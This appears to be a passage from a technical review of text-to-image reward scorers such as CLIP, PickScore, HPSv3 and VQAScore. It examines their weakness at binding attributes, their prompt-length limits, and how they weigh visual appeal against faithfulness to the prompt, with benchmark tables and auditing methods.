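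Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, give a mathematical version of the argument. If the wrong answers are captions of other images, the ideal score for image $x$ and caption $y$ is

$$s^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\mu(y)} + \phi(x)$$

where $\mu(y \mid x)$ is how often the caption accompanies that image, $\mu(y)$ is how often it occurs at all, and $\phi(x)$ depends only on the image. They then model a caption as a topic plus a mark that makes it correct or incorrect. If the share of correct captions, $\eta$, is the same for all images and topics, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The score then measures only whether the topic fits. If the wrong answers are altered copies of the right caption, the ideal score puts the correct version ahead by $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is positive as long as most of the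 original captions are correct.

The cancellation depends on that assumption, which does not quite hold for swapped colours because the swapped caption correctly describes some other picture. A perfect contrastive scorer would therefore still separate the two cubes. Ordinary batches contain the information needed to learn binding, but using it barely lowers the training loss.

Li and colleagues also tried the idea on generated images. They trained a small output layer on a frozen vision-language model to prefer an image made for its own prompt over one made for an unrelated prompt. It ranked 93% to 100% of new pairs like these correctly. But on a separate text-to-image benchmark, it agreed with the preferred choice in only 52.7% of pairs, no better than the 53.2% expected from always picking the more common label. Training on pairs generated from the same random seed, with prompts that differed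 in one detail, raised agreement to 56.0%. The benchmark has about 1,000 pairs, so the difference is only suggestive.

### Winoground's three scores

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues published the best-known test of binding, *Winoground*, in 2022. Each example has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. A scorer rates all four combinations. For the cube and the sphere, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

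| | Picture A: red cube, blue sphere | Picture B: blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Caption A: "a red cube on a blue sphere" | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Caption B: "a blue cube on a red sphere" | 0.27 | 0.33 |

An example passes the text score if the right caption scores higher than the wrong one for each picture, so the comparison is within a column. This example passes because 0.29 is higher than 0.27 and 0.33 is higher than 0.31. An example passes the image score if the right picture scores higher than the wrong one for each caption, so the comparison is within a row. This example fails because the wrong picture scores higher for caption A, 0.31 to 0.29. The group score requires passing both, so the example fails that too. The benchmark reports the percentage of examples that pass.

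A scorer that returned random numbers would pass the text score 25% of the time, because it would have to win two independent comparisons. The same holds for the image score. To pass the group score, it would have to give the two matching combinations the two highest of the four numbers. There are six equally likely ways to choose the top two, so the chance is 16.7%.

For a reward model, the image score matters most. Best-of-n selection and training both compare images under one prompt, which means they compare numbers within a row. A scorer with a perfect text score can still pick the wrong picture every time it prefers picture B in general. Splitting the four numbers into parts makes this precise. With the caption first and the picture second,

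$$s_{AA} = m + a + b + t, \qquad s_{AB} = m + a - b - t$$
$$s_{BA} = m - a + b - t, \qquad s_{BB} = m - a - b + t$$

where $m$ is the average, $a$ is the advantage of caption A whatever the picture, $b$ is the advantage of picture A whatever the caption, and $t$ is the bonus for a correct match. The text score requires $t > |a|$ and the image score requires $t > |b|$. In the table, $a$ is 0, $b$ is −0.02 and $t$ is 0.01. The scorer does respond to the binding, but picture B's head start is twice as large. Visual appeal is one obvious source of such a head start.

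This also explains why CLIP did far worse than chance on the image score in the original tests. It passed the text score in about 31% of examples but the image score in only about 10%, while people passed each in almost 90%. Random guessing would pass the image score 25% of the time, but a scorer that prefers the same picture under both captions never passes it.

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order, which pairs real photographs with correct and rearranged captions. Each item has only one picture, so it cannot yield an image score. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in tests of this kind. A model could often spot the altered caption without the picture, because the caption was clumsy or absurd, like one in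 which grass eats a horse. In the notation above, such a model succeeds through $a$ and may have no $t$. SugarCrepe's altered captions add a detail, replace one, or swap details between objects, while remaining fluent and plausible.

### What current scorers can tell apart

In November 2026, Su and colleagues ran these tests and several others on current scorers. Each item has one image, one correct prompt and one incorrect prompt, and chance is 50% throughout. The last column shows how accurately the scorers predicted which of two images people preferred on ImageReward's test set.

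| Scorer | Added detail (SugarCrepe) | Swapped details (SugarCrepe) | Same words reordered (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Number of objects (CountBench) | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.9 | 71.9 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 82.6 | 57.1 |
| PickScore | 81.6 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 91.9 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| ImageReward | 96.1 | 83.9 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
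| HPSv3 | 79.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 66.8 |
| VQAScore | 92.3 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 66.0 | 56.8 |

PickScore and HPSv2 clearly show the bag-of-words pattern. They usually detect when a prompt mentions something that is not in the picture, but they do much worse when two objects swap attributes and perform at chance on position. Both predict preferences better than CLIP but are worse at detecting swapped details, so preference fine-tuning has not fixed the problem.

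ImageReward, which uses cross-attention between words and image patches, handles swapped details much better than the scorers built on CLIP, but it is no better at position and hardly better at reordered words. The improvement may not come from cross-attention, because ImageReward's backbone, BLIP, was also trained differently from CLIP, and Su and colleagues did not test BLIP without the preference training. They also did not test MPS, the other scorer with cross-attention.

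VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to judge whether an image shows what the prompt describes, has the best results in the table for reordered words and swapped details. These results support the question-answering approach, but VQAScore does worse than plain CLIP at counting and predicts human preferences no better than CLIP does. The preference result is unsurprising, since VQAScore was not trained on preference data.

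Counting results also depend heavily on the benchmark. On the counting items of a second benchmark, CVBench, CLIP drops from 82.6% to 57.8% and HPSv3 from 87.2% to 62.7%. A single counting benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a scorer can count.

#### Did preference training damage the better models?

HPSv3 is built on a large vision-language model, a type of model that does well on these tests. Su and colleagues asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether each picture was a good image of the prompt, and used its probability of "Yes" as the score. It reached 83.4% on Winoground and 97.0% on position. HPSv3 scored 16.6 points lower on Winoground and 11 points lower on position, and Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakened the model's ability to do these tests. But Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, say they used the older Qwen2-VL as its backbone, so some of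 the gap may come from differences between the two Qwen versions.

Su and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's preference data. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.8% on Winoground, from 91.2% to 73.2% on position, and from 85.4% to 78.4% on average over all the visual tests.

Even this drop may overstate the damage. Comparing two prompts for one image removes $b$ but leaves $a$, the scorer's general lean towards one prompt. Preference training does not control $a$, because anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the loss. A preference scorer can therefore have a large, arbitrary $a$ that does not affect how it ranks images for a given prompt. On Winoground, an $a$ larger than $t$ makes the scorer choose the same caption for both pictures and get exactly half of them right. An accuracy near 50% could therefore mean either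 that the scorer ignores word order or that $a$ is large. This objection does not apply to CLIP, whose training compared captions for the same image.

One of Su and colleagues' side experiments fits this reading. Their fine-tuned model normally gets its score from a new, randomly initialized output layer. When they instead trained the model's existing probability of "Yes" on the same preference pairs, the model kept most of its accuracy on the visual tests and lost about two points of preference accuracy. Unlike a random layer, the existing probability already has sensible levels for different prompts. Another possible explanation, which they suggest, is that using the existing output preserves more of the model's earlier abilities.

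An auditor with all four scores for an example can avoid the problem, because

$$t = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(s_{AA} + s_{BB} - s_{AB} - s_{BA}\big)$$

contains neither $a$ nor $b$. A positive average $t$ shows that the scorer binds words to some extent. Comparing $t$ with $|b|$ then shows whether the effect is large enough to rank the pictures correctly.

### Ranking generated images

Two studies test rewards in ways closer to how people use them. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) correlated the scores of twelve automatic measures with people's ratings of how well generated images matched compositional prompts. The table shows rank correlations for some of these measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

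| Scorer | Colour | Position in the plane | Position in depth | Number | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

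PickScore does worse than CLIPScore everywhere in this table except on number, so training on preferences did not make it better at assessing composition. ImageReward is much better on colour, which is consistent with its result on swapped details. VQAScore leads clearly on complex prompts but not on depth or number. Measures that split the prompt into several questions did better in some categories. The DA Score, which checks each object and its attributes separately, reached 0.77 on colour, and TIFA reached 0.53 on number.

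These figures are better than the Winoground results, partly because the task is easier. The images came from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion v1.4, which often leave out an object, an error that a bag-of-words scorer can detect. However, Kasaei and colleagues report one correlation per category rather than per prompt. If they pooled images made for different prompts, arbitrary differences in a preference scorer's average score from prompt to prompt would have lowered its correlation.

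*CAST* (2026) takes pairs of images generated from the same prompt and checks whether PickScore ranks them in the same order as GenEval 2, an automatic test that verifies attributes, counts and spatial relations separately. For images from four generators, the rankings matched on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. PickScore's ranking therefore gives very little information about which image got the composition right. In some of the pairs where the rankings differed, the composition error may have lowered the image's PickScore, but by less than its better appearance raised it.

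### Evidence that CLIP can be good enough

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, reached a more favourable view of CLIP. Their method, Mask-GRPO, trains a generator to raise its CLIP score. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and the training signal for image $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_j$ is its reward. Only differences within the group count, so CLIP does not need to know whether a picture of four vases is correct. It only needs to score that picture above one with three.

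They tested this on ten prompts of the form "a photo of four vases". For each prompt, they generated a correct image and used CLIP to score it against the original prompt and against versions with half and twice the number. The original prompt scored highest all ten times, with averages of 35.2 for the right number, 31.0 for half and 31.7 for double. Random guessing among the three prompts would pick the original all ten times about once in 59,000 attempts, so CLIP clearly responds to the number word.

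However, the test is fairly easy, because halving or doubling a count is usually a bigger change than adding or removing one object. In four of the ten cases the original number was two, so the halved prompt asked for one object, which looks quite different from a pair. Luo and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the same image, whereas their training changes the image for a fixed prompt.

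The training results are better evidence. On GenEval, a benchmark of short compositional prompts, the generator's overall score rose from 0.53 to 0.73, although the training prompts did not resemble GenEval's. Its score for counting rose from 0.49 to 0.69, for relative position from 0.11 to 0.35, and for giving two objects their own colours from 0.28 to 0.59.

Some of this could come from bag-of-words scoring. The generator's score for drawing both requested objects also rose, from 0.52 to 0.90, and a picture cannot have the right arrangement if one object is missing. If that were the only change, the position score would have risen proportionally to about 0.19, and the colour score to about 0.48. The actual scores are higher, which suggests that CLIP also rewarded correct arrangements to some degree, although the calculation is rough because each category has its own prompts.

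Training with CLIP can improve position even though CLIP is close to chance on it, because training adds up the signal from thousands of comparisons. Even a small $t$ gradually moves the generator in the right direction, provided that the other differences between images are unrelated to correctness and average out. Best-of-n selection makes a single choice for each prompt, so those differences don't average out. To measure how well CLIP does at selection, Li and colleagues generated 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts and used an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. A random pick was correct 76.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 95.6%. CLIP gained 3.0 points over random, about a sixth of the possible gain. Their best selector gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 10.3. An interval of similar width around CLIP's gain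 would include zero.

### Text beyond the window

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, that is fewer than 60 words. Standard CLIP software cuts off the rest, so for every image $x$

$$s(p, x) = s(\text{first 77 tokens of } p,\; x)$$

If the prompt asks for a green door in its hundredth word, a picture with a green door gets no credit for it.

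Li and colleagues compared CLIP scores for 22,000 pairs of captions, each pair containing an original and an altered caption for the same image. The captions averaged about 150 words, and a typical alteration changed one colour, number or position word. In 43% of the pairs, the change came after CLIP's 77th token, so the score did not change. Across all pairs, the median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

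Some real prompts are longer still. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 310 difficult prompts from a public website where people compare image generators. The prompts average about 430 words and about 30 separate requirements. A scorer with CLIP's window would read roughly the first eighth of such a prompt, or about four requirements if they are evenly spread. Ban and colleagues chose these prompts for their difficulty, so most real prompts are probably shorter.

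PickScore and HPSv2 share CLIP's design, so they should have the same limit, but Li and colleagues measured their 43% only on CLIP, not on any preference scorer. An auditor can test a scorer directly by taking a long prompt, reversing a requirement near the end and scoring the same image again. If the two scores are identical to the last digit, the change never reached the scorer. Moving the same requirement to the front should then change the score. The test also shows whether the software around a model cuts the prompt before the model's own limit.

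Scorers built on large vision-language models accept much longer prompts, but the extra text may not affect the ranking. Ban and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the only reward. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while faithfulness to the prompt fell by about 14%. To measure faithfulness, they split each prompt into yes-or-no questions and had another vision-language model answer them. If it found no dog, for example, every question about the dog's colour or position also counted as a "no". This judge agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. The result shows that a 77-token window is not the only cause of unfaithful images. HPSv3 may have processed the whole prompt but given more weight to appearance.

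A prompt that fits in the window could still be too long for a scorer to use well. PickScore and HPSv2 encode all the details in one vector, so each added detail may weaken the influence of the others. None of these studies measured that effect in a preference scorer. An auditor could measure it by taking two images that differ in one requested detail, adding further details to the prompt that are true of both images, and plotting the gap between the two scores against prompt length. The average score at each length would not isolate the effect, because it compares scores across prompts.

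### Rewording the prompt

Tran and Rossetto tested how much wording matters to several CLIP models. They ranked about a million video frames by their match to 190 search queries, altered the queries, and compared the new rankings with the old ones, giving more weight to the top places. Even a full stop at the end of a query changed the rankings. Using synonyms, paraphrasing, or reducing a query to its keywords or nouns changed them a great deal. Shuffling the words of these shortened queries had a smaller effect, which again points to bag-of-words behaviour, but they did not test shuffled full sentences.

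CLIP thus tends to ignore changes of order that alter the meaning and to respond to changes of wording that do not. To separate overreaction from a real change in the query, Tran and Rossetto defined a brittleness index:

$$B = \log\left(\frac{\text{instability} \times \text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the original and altered query}}\right)$$

Instability is the disagreement between the two rankings, and the distances are between text embeddings. Brittleness was highest for trivial edits such as punctuation, partly because such edits make the formula's denominator very small. A collection of a million frames also contains many frames with nearly equal scores, which a tiny shift in the query can reorder.

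Tran and Rossetto did not test any preference scorers, and a choice among four or twelve images may be more stable than a search through a million. An auditor can check this by scoring the same images under several paraphrases of one prompt and counting how often the winner changes. The auditor can also repeat an audit under those paraphrases, much as Mannering and colleagues repeated theirs under different captions, to see whether its result holds for more than one wording.

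## Measuring visual appeal against faithfulness to the prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a dog in a red hat and a generator makes two pictures. One has lovely light and composition but a blue hat, and the other is dull but has the right hat. How a scorer ranks them reflects how it weighs visual appeal (how good a picture looks, whatever the prompt) against faithfulness (how far it shows what the prompt asks for). Preference scorers learn this weighting from the choices they train on, and nobody sets it directly. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe one set of rankings in which annotators put image quality ahead of a match with the text.

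### Estimating the exchange rate

Su and colleagues split a score into a part that depends only on the image and a remainder:

$$u(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[s(p, x)\big], \qquad v(p, x) = s(p, x) - u(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the image's average score over many prompts, and $v(p, x)$ is what the particular prompt adds or takes away. Under one prompt, the gap between two images is

$$s(p, A) - s(p, B) = \big[u(A) - u(B)\big] + \big[v(p, A) - v(p, B)\big]$$

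Training on ordinary preference pairs fits only this sum. If people usually chose the image that was both prettier and more faithful, a scorer can predict their choices from $u$ and learn little about $v$. An auditor can estimate $u$ by averaging an image's scores under a few hundred unrelated prompts, but this average is only a rough measure of visual appeal. For example, if many of the prompts ask for people, any picture of a person will have a high average.

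An exchange rate therefore needs ratings from outside the scorer. The auditor collects pairs of images made for the same prompt in which the prettier image is the less faithful one. When one image wins on both counts, almost any scorer will pick it, so such pairs reveal little about the weights. One group of people then rates the appeal of each image without seeing the prompt, and another group rates its faithfulness. Using separate groups keeps a good-looking picture from earning extra marks for faithfulness. The last step is a logistic regression of the scorer's choice on the two differences:

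$$\log \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)} = \beta_a\, \Delta_{\text{appeal}} + \beta_f\, \Delta_{\text{faith}}$$

$P(A)$ is the probability that the scorer ranks image $A$ above image $B$, and each $\Delta$ is the rating of $A$ minus the rating of $B$. A scorer always gives the same answer for the same pair, so the probability reflects properties of the images that the two ratings don't capture. The equation has no constant term because swapping the two images must reverse the prediction.

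The following numbers are invented. They describe 400 conflicting pairs, 100 in each row, with both qualities rated from 1 to 5.

| Prettier image's lead in appeal | Its deficit in faithfulness | Scorer picks the prettier image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 60 of 100 |
| 1 point | 2 points | 40 of 100 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 83 of 100 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 69 of 100 |

The third row has one more point of appeal than the first, and the log-odds rise from $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ to $\ln(83/17) = 1.59$. The second row has one more point of faithfulness deficit than the first, and the log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.41. The regression gives $\beta_a \approx 1.2$ and $\beta_f \approx 0.8$, so the exchange rate is $1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5$, meaning that one point of appeal offsets a faithfulness deficit of 1.5 points.

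To judge whether 1.5 is too high, the auditor asks people which image they would choose under each prompt and runs the same regression on their answers. If people's coefficients were 0.7 and 1.4 (also invented), their ratio would be 0.5, and the scorer would be giving appeal three times as much weight relative to faithfulness as people do. Multiplying all of a scorer's outputs by a constant does not change the ratio, so scorers with different output scales can be compared. The ratio still depends on the scales used to rate appeal and faithfulness, so the comparison must use the same pairs and the same ratings.

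Noise in the ratings tends to shrink the coefficients, so if raters agree less about appeal than about faithfulness, the estimated rate will probably be too low. The estimate also becomes unstable when $\beta_f$ is close to zero, and an auditor should then report the two coefficients separately.

The third problem is that a high rate has two possible causes. The scorer may weight appeal heavily, or it may fail to detect the error, as PickScore and HPSv2 often do when objects are in the wrong place. To find out which, the auditor can score both dog pictures under "a red hat" and under "a blue hat" and calculate the matching bonus $t$ from the four scores, as for the cubes and spheres. If $t$ is near zero, the scorer did not detect the colour of the hat, so the pair can't show how it weighs appeal against faithfulness.

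### Prompts that ask for an unattractive image

Visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt conflict most when the prompt asks for something usually judged ugly, such as blur, clashing colours or a bleak mood. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers with such anti-aesthetic prompts.

The researchers started with 300 captions of everyday scenes from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They took descriptions of bad ratings on 12 aesthetic dimensions, such as lighting, colour and detail, from the labelling guidelines of another reward model, VisionReward. For each caption, they drew two to four dimensions at random, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B combined the caption and the descriptions into an anti-aesthetic prompt. Ten image generators then made one image from the original caption and one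 from the new prompt.

Each pair of images yields four scores, as in Winoground, because the scorer rates both images under both prompts. Write $p_o$ and $I_o$ for the original caption and its image, and $p_a$ and $I_a$ for the anti-aesthetic ones. With $b$ as the head start of $I_o$ and $t$ as the matching bonus,

$$s(p_o, I_o) - s(p_o, I_a) = 2(t + b)$$
$$s(p_a, I_a) - s(p_a, I_o) = 2(t - b)$$

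Under the original caption, $I_o$ is both the more appealing image and the more faithful one. Under the anti-aesthetic prompt, $I_o$ is still more appealing but the other image is more faithful, so the scorer ranks them correctly only if $t$ is larger than $b$. In one example, the prompt described a poorly lit, noisy, low-quality picture. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched it and 11.56 to the clean one.

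The table shows how often each scorer picked the image that better fitted the anti-aesthetic prompt. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B's choices as the correct answers and left out ties.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
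| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

BLIP and CLIP, which have had no preference training, do best. The prompts are therefore not too hard to interpret, at least for models that can match a word like "blurry" to a blurry picture. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training causes the errors. The closest comparison is between BLIP and ImageReward, which started from BLIP and scores 20 points lower. Each later version of HPS also does worse than the one before.

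Accuracy alone is a little misleading here, because most of the F1 scores that Guo and colleagues report imply that the anti-aesthetic image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten or more. A scorer that always favoured ugly pictures would therefore have done very well. The area under the ROC curve guards against this by measuring whether a scorer favours the anti-aesthetic image more strongly when that image is the right answer. A value of 0.5 means no relation. BLIP and CLIP stay well above 0.5, so their scores do reflect how well the image fits the prompt. HPSv3's 0.385 means that it favoured the anti-aesthetic image more strongly when that image was the wrong answer. A scorer that judges by visual appeal would behave this way, because the wrong answers include cases where the generator failed to follow the request and made another attractive picture.

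#### How far the labels and prompts can be trusted

The correct answers are uncertain because the judge was a vision-language model. Guo and colleagues compared its judgments with human ratings and found a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They regard 0.80 as strong agreement. A second model, GPT-5-Chat, matched the labels in 85.3% of pairs, almost the same as PickScore's 85.1%, although Guo and colleagues lowered GPT-5-Chat's figure by counting its ties as votes for the original image. Debatable labels could therefore explain some of the shortfall for PickScore and HPS, but HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scored too low for this to explain their results.

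The prompts are also unusual because few users ask for several visual flaws at once. The resulting gaps in appeal are probably much larger than those between ordinary candidates. With the invented human coefficients above, a four-point lead in appeal would cancel a two-point deficit in faithfulness. A scorer that weighs the two exactly as people do for ordinary prompts could therefore fail half of such pairs. The accuracies show which scorers still favor faithfulness when it conflicts sharply with appeal, but they don't measure how scorers weigh the two for everyday prompts.

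People would presumably not apply their everyday rate here, because someone who asks for a bleak, blurry picture no longer wants the pretty one. An auditor can allow for this with an extra term:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)} = \beta_a\, \Delta_{\text{appeal}} + \beta_f\, \Delta_{\text{faith}} + \gamma\, z\, \Delta_{\text{appeal}}$$

where $z$ is 1 for anti-aesthetic prompts and 0 for the rest. For people, $\gamma$ should be clearly negative. A $\gamma$ near zero for a scorer would show that the request does not change the value it gives to appeal, which is a more specific fault than a high exchange rate.

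Guo and colleagues attribute the low accuracies to the scorers' intended goal, which is to find pictures that most people like, rather than to a malfunction. One objection is that the effects requested in the prompts are technical flaws and that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They answer that only low clarity might count as a flaw, that photographers also use blur on purpose, and that a default should give way when a user explicitly asks for something else. However, their labels record which image fits the prompt better, while preference scorers are meant to predict which image people would choose. For these prompts the two are probably the same image, but nobody asked the raters which one they would choose.

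#### Anger, fear and sadness

Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test in which only the emotion was meant to change. They had the generator Nano Banana make a picture expressing happiness and then edit it to show anger, fear or sadness. The prompt described the negative emotion, and a scorer was right if it picked the picture showing that emotion.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
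| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

HPSv3 does badly even on these prompts, which are far more ordinary than a request for several visual flaws. The result is harder to dismiss as a reasonable penalty for poor quality, because an angry or sad picture is not a technical failure.

However, the happy picture is always the original and the others are always edited copies, so a penalty for editing would appear to be a penalty for negative emotion. BLIP's accuracy shows that the edited emotions are recognizable, but it does not show that the edits preserved image quality. Researchers could distinguish the two penalties by passing the happy picture through the editor without changing its emotion, or by editing sad originals to look happy.

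There is similar evidence from a generator trained on a related scorer. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards. Guo and colleagues prompted both models for faces with a stated emotion and used BLIP to rate how well the emotion showed. DanceFlux was rated lower than Flux Dev for anger (0.27 versus 0.51) but higher for happiness (0.61 versus 0.50).

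#### Photographs and paintings

All the images so far came from generators, so Guo and colleagues also tested real photographs. They searched AVA, a collection from photography websites, for pictures with deliberate effects such as motion blur and grain, and kept 2,928. A language model wrote two captions for each, one describing the content and the effect and the other only the content. The generator Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that describes the effect.

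The clean picture scored an average of 5.90 points higher on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of degraded film and about 8 points for both intentional blur and extreme exposure.

The two pictures differ in more than the effect, since one is a photograph and the other is generated. Guo and colleagues report that the gap stays large with generators whose output looks less polished. A more direct control would compare conventional photographs from the same websites with generated pictures under plain captions. Any lead the generated pictures have in that comparison should be subtracted from the 5.90. The differences between effects are more informative than the average, because every effect involves the same contrast between a photograph and a generated picture.

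The result for paintings is weaker than it sounds because it compares a preference scorer's averages across different sets of prompts, and such averages are not comparable. HPSv3 gave an average score of 5.86 to about 10,000 real paintings captioned by a vision-language model. That would rank tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators, which used other prompts. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished generated images often score 10 to 15.

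Guo and colleagues checked that the paintings matched their captions. BLIP's average was 0.996, and it dropped to 0.086 when they shuffled the captions. This rules out bad captions as the reason for the low scores, but not the difference in prompts. Generating a picture from each painting's caption and scoring both under that caption would remove the problem. (LAION-Aesthetics, which ignores the prompt, needs a different test, and its scores for museum art belong with the evidence on artistic styles.)

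### The opposite complaint: too little credit for rich detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers err in the other direction. In their account, scorers mark down richly detailed images because these show more than the prompt mentions. They approximate the CLIP score of image $v$ and text $t$ by

$$\text{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v; t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big[I(v; t) + I(v \mid t)\big]}}$$

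where $I(v; t)$ is the information that image and text share, $I(t)$ is the information in the text, and $I(v \mid t)$ is what the image contains beyond the text, such as texture and atmosphere. Suppose that the text holds 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. With 5 further units of detail, the score is $4 / \sqrt{4 \cdot 9} = 0.67$. With 12 further units it falls to $4 / \sqrt{4 \cdot 16} = 0.50$, although the image is no less faithful.

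The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, so the argument depends on measurements. A cosine between two embeddings does not measure shared information, and CLIP's image embedding may leave out much of the detail that captions omit.

Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had a language model add fitting details of style and setting. Six generators made images from both versions. The table shows average scores for three of the generators, first for images from the short prompts and then for images from the expanded ones.

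| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.333 → 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 0.982 → 0.967 |
| HPSv2 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 0.279 → 0.278 |
| PickScore | 20.689 → 20.395 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 22.021 → 21.899 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.884 → 6.169 | 6.555 → 6.780 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

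Every scorer that takes the prompt as input gives the richer images a lower average score, while LAION-Aesthetics gives them a higher one. For the stronger generators, though, the preference scorers' averages differ only slightly between the richer and plainer images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, PickScore's gap of 0.022 corresponds to a predicted 50.5% chance that a person picks the plainer image, and ImageReward's gap of 0.041 corresponds to 51%. CLIP and HPSv2 scores are both cosine similarities, but CLIP's average falls by 0.014 and HPSv2's by only 0.001.

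The drops are largest for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but those scores may have fallen because the images really were less faithful. That generator is old and weak, and a longer prompt gives it more chances to leave out the main subject. Ba and colleagues filtered the enriched prompts to make sure they kept the original content, but the generator may still have failed to draw it.

The comparison also includes no human judgments. Ba and colleagues take the rise in the aesthetic score as a sign that people would prefer the richer images. Someone who typed a short prompt may like the added background or find it distracting, so only people's choices can show whether the small drop is a prediction bias.

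#### Two scores in place of one

Ba and colleagues propose to score the two qualities separately and multiply the results. Their ICT score (for "image-contained-text") measures how much of the prompt the image shows, and it has a ceiling. For the lesser images in their training data, the target is

$$C(I, P) = \min\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(I, P)}{\theta},\, 1\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the level at which an image counts as showing everything in the prompt. If $\theta$ were 0.30, CLIP scores of 0.340 and 0.326 would both become 1, and the penalty for extra detail would disappear. The second score, HP (for "high preference"), looks only at the image.

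Both models learn from triplets. The images $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the rejected and the preferred image from a Pick-a-Pic comparison, and $I_3$ is a new image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an enriched prompt. The training target gives $I_3$ a full ICT score of 1 by definition. HP learns to rank the three images in order with the loss

$$L = \max\big(0,\, m - [h(I_2) - h(I_1)]\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - [h(I_3) - h(I_2)]\big)$$

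where $h$ is the HP score and $m$, set at 0.2, is the lead that the better image should have.

Multiplying the scores makes the trade-off between them proportional, so an image with a 10% lower ICT score needs an HP score about 11% higher to match. Once images reach the ICT ceiling, additional faithfulness doesn't raise their combined scores, and only HP affects their ranking.

| Scorer | Picks $I_2$ over $I_1$ | Picks $I_3$ over $I_2$ | Picks $I_3$ over $I_1$ |
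|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |

Ba and colleagues report an improvement of nearly ten points in average accuracy over PickScore. All of it comes from the two columns with $I_3$, where the enriched image is the right answer by construction. People judged only the pairs in the first column, and there the combined score is eight points less accurate than PickScore. The accuracy of 100% may also come from recognizing a generator's look rather than judging quality, since $I_3$ always comes from one new generator and the other two images mostly come from older ones.

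The table also weakens the original complaint, because PickScore and HPSv2 rank the richer image first in more than 70% of the pairs with $I_2$. This may be because the richer image comes from a better generator, but even then, any penalty for extra detail is small enough for other qualities to outweigh it.

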